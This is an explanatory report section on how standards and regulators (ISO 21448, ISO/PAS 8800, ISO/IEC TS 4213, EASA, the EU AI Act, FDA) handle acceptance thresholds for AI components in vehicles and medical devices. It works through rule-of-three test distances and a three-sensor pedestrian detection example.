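Counting misses in service is difficult, because a missed sign produces no alert. The operator could compare the aircraft's route with a map of the signs after each flight. For other systems, someone has to work out what the right answer would have been. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) considers a monitor that can overrule a self-driving car's plan. If the monitor lets the plan go ahead, the next few seconds show whether that was right, but if it brakes, analysts have to simulate what would have happened otherwise.

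Records also need to specify whether a monitor failed by missing a danger or by braking unnecessarily. Salako and Muhammad show that without this detail, an assessor can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions even when trying to be cautious. Before release, a company can run a new component in shadow mode, where it processes live data but doesn't control the vehicle. This adds realistic trials without adding risk, although it cannot show how other drivers would have reacted to the component's decisions.

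## What standards and regulators ask for

The main international standards for AI in vehicles don't limit how many pedestrians a detector may miss. Regulators have set performance limits for a few products. US law, for example, sets accuracy limits for some glucose sensors. For most AI components, the official texts either define how to calculate a metric or prescribe how a developer should choose and justify a limit.

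### Official formulas for metrics

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish joint standards on AI, which are voluntary unless a law or contract requires them. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Assessment of machine learning classification performance* (ISO/IEC TS 4213, 2022) covers the usual metrics for classifiers, including recall, precision, F-beta and AUROC. It also covers speed and energy use, and precautions such as keeping information from the test data out of training.

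ISO/IEC TS 4213 warns that accuracy can mislead when one class is much larger than the others, and leaves the choice of metric to the developer because the right metric depends on the use. It has no clause on expected cost or calibration.

TS 4213 also lists statistical tests for whether classifiers really differ, but a pass/fail test compares each classifier with a required level of performance. If one detector finds 900 of 1,000 pedestrians and another finds 850, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but both detectors fail if the acceptance threshold is 95%.

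TS 4213 covers only classification, so it doesn't help developers of distance estimators and other numerical components. Its planned replacement, ISO/IEC's *Performance measurement for AI classification, regression, clustering and recommendation tasks* (2026), will include them. In mid-2026 the draft reached the enquiry stage, in which national standards bodies comment and vote, and the German body DIN still lists ISO/IEC 4213 as a draft. Agreed formulas would be useful for regression, where researchers have published several contradictory versions of the same score for engine-life predictions.

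### A criterion for the vehicle and a target for the test

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) gives the example of an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a car ahead and brakes on a motorway, although nothing in the system is broken.

ISO (2022) uses "acceptance criterion" for the risk of the whole vehicle, not for the pass/fail rule of a component. The criterion represents the absence of unreasonable risk, such as a limit of one accident per X km, taken from traffic statistics. A validation target is a value that a company uses to argue that the vehicle meets the criterion, such as no hazardous behaviour during a test drive of Y hours. The standard doesn't specify X or Y, so each developer has to supply the numbers.

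Converting an acceptable rate of harm into an acceptable rate of hazardous behaviour requires an assumption about how often that behaviour leads to harm. Suppose a company accepts one injury from needless braking per million kilometres and assumes that one needless braking in 20 injures somebody. The car may then brake needlessly once in 50,000 km, and by the rule of three the company has to drive 150,000 km without such an event. If the company instead assumes that one in 100 injures somebody, 30,000 km is enough. An assessor should therefore check that assumption as carefully as the test drive.

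A company can also set a criterion without using accident rates. ISO suggests comparing an unwanted steering correction with a gust of side wind, which drivers can already handle. This comparison helps the company limit how strongly the system may steer, but not how often it may steer wrongly.

ISO defines unreasonable risk as risk that is unacceptable according to "valid societal moral concepts", which leaves companies to choose how to apply the idea. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list four principles in use:

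- The new system is, overall, at least as good as the existing one (known by its French initials, GAMAB).
- Its benefits to safety outweigh any new risks (positive risk balance).
- The risk is as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).
- The system adds little to the lowest natural death rate of any age group (minimal endogenous mortality).

Abbaspour and colleagues write that these principles keep the risk no higher than that of a competent human driver or an existing system. This is true of the first, but ALARP depends on what a further improvement would cost, not on how well people drive. A system can also meet one principle and fail another. Suppose a system prevents 20 deaths among car occupants and causes five among cyclists. It has a positive risk balance, but if a cheap software change would prevent the cyclists' deaths, its risk is not as low as reasonably practicable.

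### The missing step from vehicle to component

ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024) extends the existing road-vehicle standards to AI components. It includes a method for deriving safety requirements for these components, a short clause on designing metrics and thresholds, and an annex of typical metrics. ISO says it cannot give detailed requirements for reaching an acceptably low risk because the applications vary so much and the technology changes so quickly. The document does not cover hazard and risk analysis because engineers do this for the whole vehicle under other standards.

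*Safety integrity framework for automated driving*, a paper by researchers from BMW and its partners, argues that ISO/PAS 8800 leaves out the hardest step, which is breaking the vehicle's acceptance criterion down into error rates for the AI component. According to the paper, the standard assumes that somebody has already done this. ISO 21448 calls for such a breakdown at higher levels of automation, but the paper finds it vague on how to do it.

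Setting a limit for each component matters less when a driver supervises the car. The BMW researchers give the example of a lane-keeping system that is allowed to fail once in 1,000 hours because the driver can correct it. By the rule of three, 3,000 hours of driving without a failure would show that it meets this limit. At level 3 (conditional automation), the car drives itself and the person only has to be ready to take over when asked. If the limit were one failure in ten million hours, the same test would take 30 million hours. The company therefore has to test the components separately, which requires a limit for each.

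The criticism is fair, although its authors have a framework of their own to promote. They developed it for BMW's first level 3 system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. In a simplified example, a camera, a lidar and a radar look for pedestrians, and the car brakes if at least two of them detect one. In 1,000 encounters, the three sensors miss 0, 1 and 2 pedestrians. The researchers estimate their miss rates cautiously as 1/1002, 2/1002 and 3/1002. If the misses are independent, the chance that at least two sensors miss the same pedestrian is

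p = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃ ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁵

Testing the system as a single unit would take about 100,000 failure-free encounters to reach the same estimate. The researchers assume that failures are independent only for a first analysis. If heavy spray blinds two sensors at once in one encounter in 10,000, the real failure rate is at least nine times as high as the estimate. A test of 1,000 encounters has only about a 10% chance of including such a case.

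### What happens when teams apply the standards

Abbaspour and colleagues describe a general way to divide the vehicle's criterion among classes of scenario, trace each hazard to its causes and set a measurable target for each class. Their example is a level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly reports that a road is suitable, drivers may let go where they still need to steer.

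ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics, rates hazards by how severe they are, how often the situation arises and how easily a driver can control it. The hands-off function received the lowest rating, which requires only ordinary quality management. Abbaspour and colleagues warn that teams often exclude AI components with this rating from rigorous safety analysis, although errors in these components can still be dangerous. Without that analysis, teams also set no acceptance threshold for the component.

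They do not derive a threshold for this case, however. They assume that the risk exceeds the criterion without giving a figure for either, and they derive the requirement that the car use different kinds of sensing to stay within its permitted area. An evaluator would still need to know how often the software is allowed to be wrong.

Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues, in *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, apply the process in ISO/PAS 8800 to a factory robot arm that must stop when a person comes near. Their top-level requirement is that a forceful collision with a worker be improbable. They consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the model from that requirement, so they start with an incomplete specification and repeat the cycle of training, testing and correction until they have enough evidence of safety.

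Teams can sometimes derive a performance threshold. Pai derived a required recall of 90% for a system that detects "no entry" signs, though he had to assume that misses were independent. Improving a model repeatedly is sensible, but it doesn't replace a threshold, because a team that sets none in advance can be tempted to accept whatever its latest model scores.

AMLAS already offers a method for deriving component requirements, and BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies ISO/PAS 8800 to an object detector. ISO's *Road Vehicles — AI Safety — Part 2* (2026), part of a forthcoming full international standard, will set general requirements for any AI technique, and later parts can add details for particular methods. Work began in June 2026 on ISO's *Methods and metrics for evaluating road vehicle AI safety* (2026), a technical report that will give information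 but set no requirements.

### Aviation, EU law and medical devices

Aviation regulators limit how often a failure of a given severity may occur, such as once per 1,000 flight hours for the minor failure in the taxiing example, but they have no equivalent limit for a neural network's errors. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued the second version of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper covers systems that assist people or work with them as a team, and EASA expects applicants to choose metrics suited to the application. In November 2025, EASA published a first proposal for rules on trustworthy AI. The industry bodies SAE and EUROCAE set up a joint group to write a standard, numbered ARP6983 and ED-324, for developing and certifying aircraft systems that use machine learning.

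Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, and requires their makers to declare that level and the metrics used to measure it in the instructions for use. Article 9 requires makers to test against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that they defined beforehand. Neither article sets a required value or specifies a metric. A maker could therefore declare only accuracy, a metric on which even the silent pedestrian model scored 99.9%.

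The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as safety components in the supply of gas or electricity, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers. Cars and aircraft remain under their own laws, so Article 15 does not apply to them directly.

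FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on medical devices with AI recommends reporting performance with confidence intervals and separately for relevant groups of patients. It sets no general minimum for performance. FDA also lets makers submit a plan for future changes to a model, including the tests each new version must pass. Once FDA authorises the plan, the maker can update the model within the plan's limits without a new application. The maker proposes the acceptance threshold but cannot lower it later without FDA's agreement.

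| Text | What it fixes | Where it deals with metrics or limits | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| FDA rule for glucose sensors | Numbers | Section 862.1355 | In force |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Formulas for classifiers | Clauses 6 and 7 | Published in 2022; replacement in draft |
| ISO 21448 | Procedure | Clause 6.5; definitions 3.1 and 3.33 | Published in 2022; due for revision |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Procedure | Clause 9.5.5; Annex H | Published in 2024; full standard in preparation |
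| EASA concept paper | Procedure | Guidance on safety assessment | Issue 2 in 2024; rules proposed in 2025 |
| EU AI Act | Procedure and a duty to declare results | Articles 9 and 15 | In force; high-risk duties start in December 2027 |
| FDA guidance on AI devices | Recommended procedure | Advice on performance validation | Draft of January 2025 |

### The dispute over fixed numbers

A fixed number lets people compare products and gives regulators a limit to enforce. Anyone with the test data can check whether 85% of a glucose sensor's low readings are within the allowed error. When the company sets its own limit, as UL 4600 also allows, an assessor has to check a long argument for weak steps, and two assessors may disagree. A company also can't gradually adjust a number set by an outsider to match what its product achieves.

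But numerical limits become outdated as the data behind them changes. *Contributing Factors to Consider While Defining Acceptance Criteria and Validation Targets* (2022) points out that current acceptance criteria for self-driving cars rely heavily on records of past deaths and of ordinary driving. If deaths per kilometre fall by half and the limit stays the same, a new system could meet the limit and still be twice as dangerous as the cars around it.

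A fatality rate that seems acceptable for one car can seem too high for a whole fleet. Suppose human drivers cause one death per 500 million km. A million automated cars that each drive 15,000 km a year and match this rate would cause 30 deaths a year. Fraunhofer's *What is an acceptable risk?* announces a proposal for a different reference, "effectively no fleet incidents". This target allows fewer incidents per kilometre as the fleet grows.

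A performance limit set for a component in one design can also be wrong for another. Pai's permitted miss rate of 12.4% per image assumes that the system needs six detections in 12 images. If one detection were enough, the system could meet the same safety limit with a network that missed 49%, again assuming independent misses. A regulator that capped the miss rate at 12.4% would reject that design even if its false alert rate were low enough.

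A component can also meet the required number and still be unsafe, like the sign detector with a blind spot in 1% of approaches. Fraunhofer makes the broader point that quantitative criteria cover only some of a system's safety-relevant properties.

These objections apply most strongly to numeric limits on a component deep inside a system. Every glucose sensor gives the patient a reading in the same units, and a laboratory can measure the true value, so FDA can set limits for the reading. The US rule on emergency braking requires tests of the whole car rather than its detector. For a detector, it makes more sense for regulators to limit the harm from the vehicle and for the developer to derive the detector's threshold and show the calculation.

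Regulators can also set the metric, the test conditions and the required confidence, but let the company choose the threshold as long as it commits to one before the test. The company then can't lower the threshold after a bad result. It could still choose a lax one, so someone independent has to review how the company derived it.
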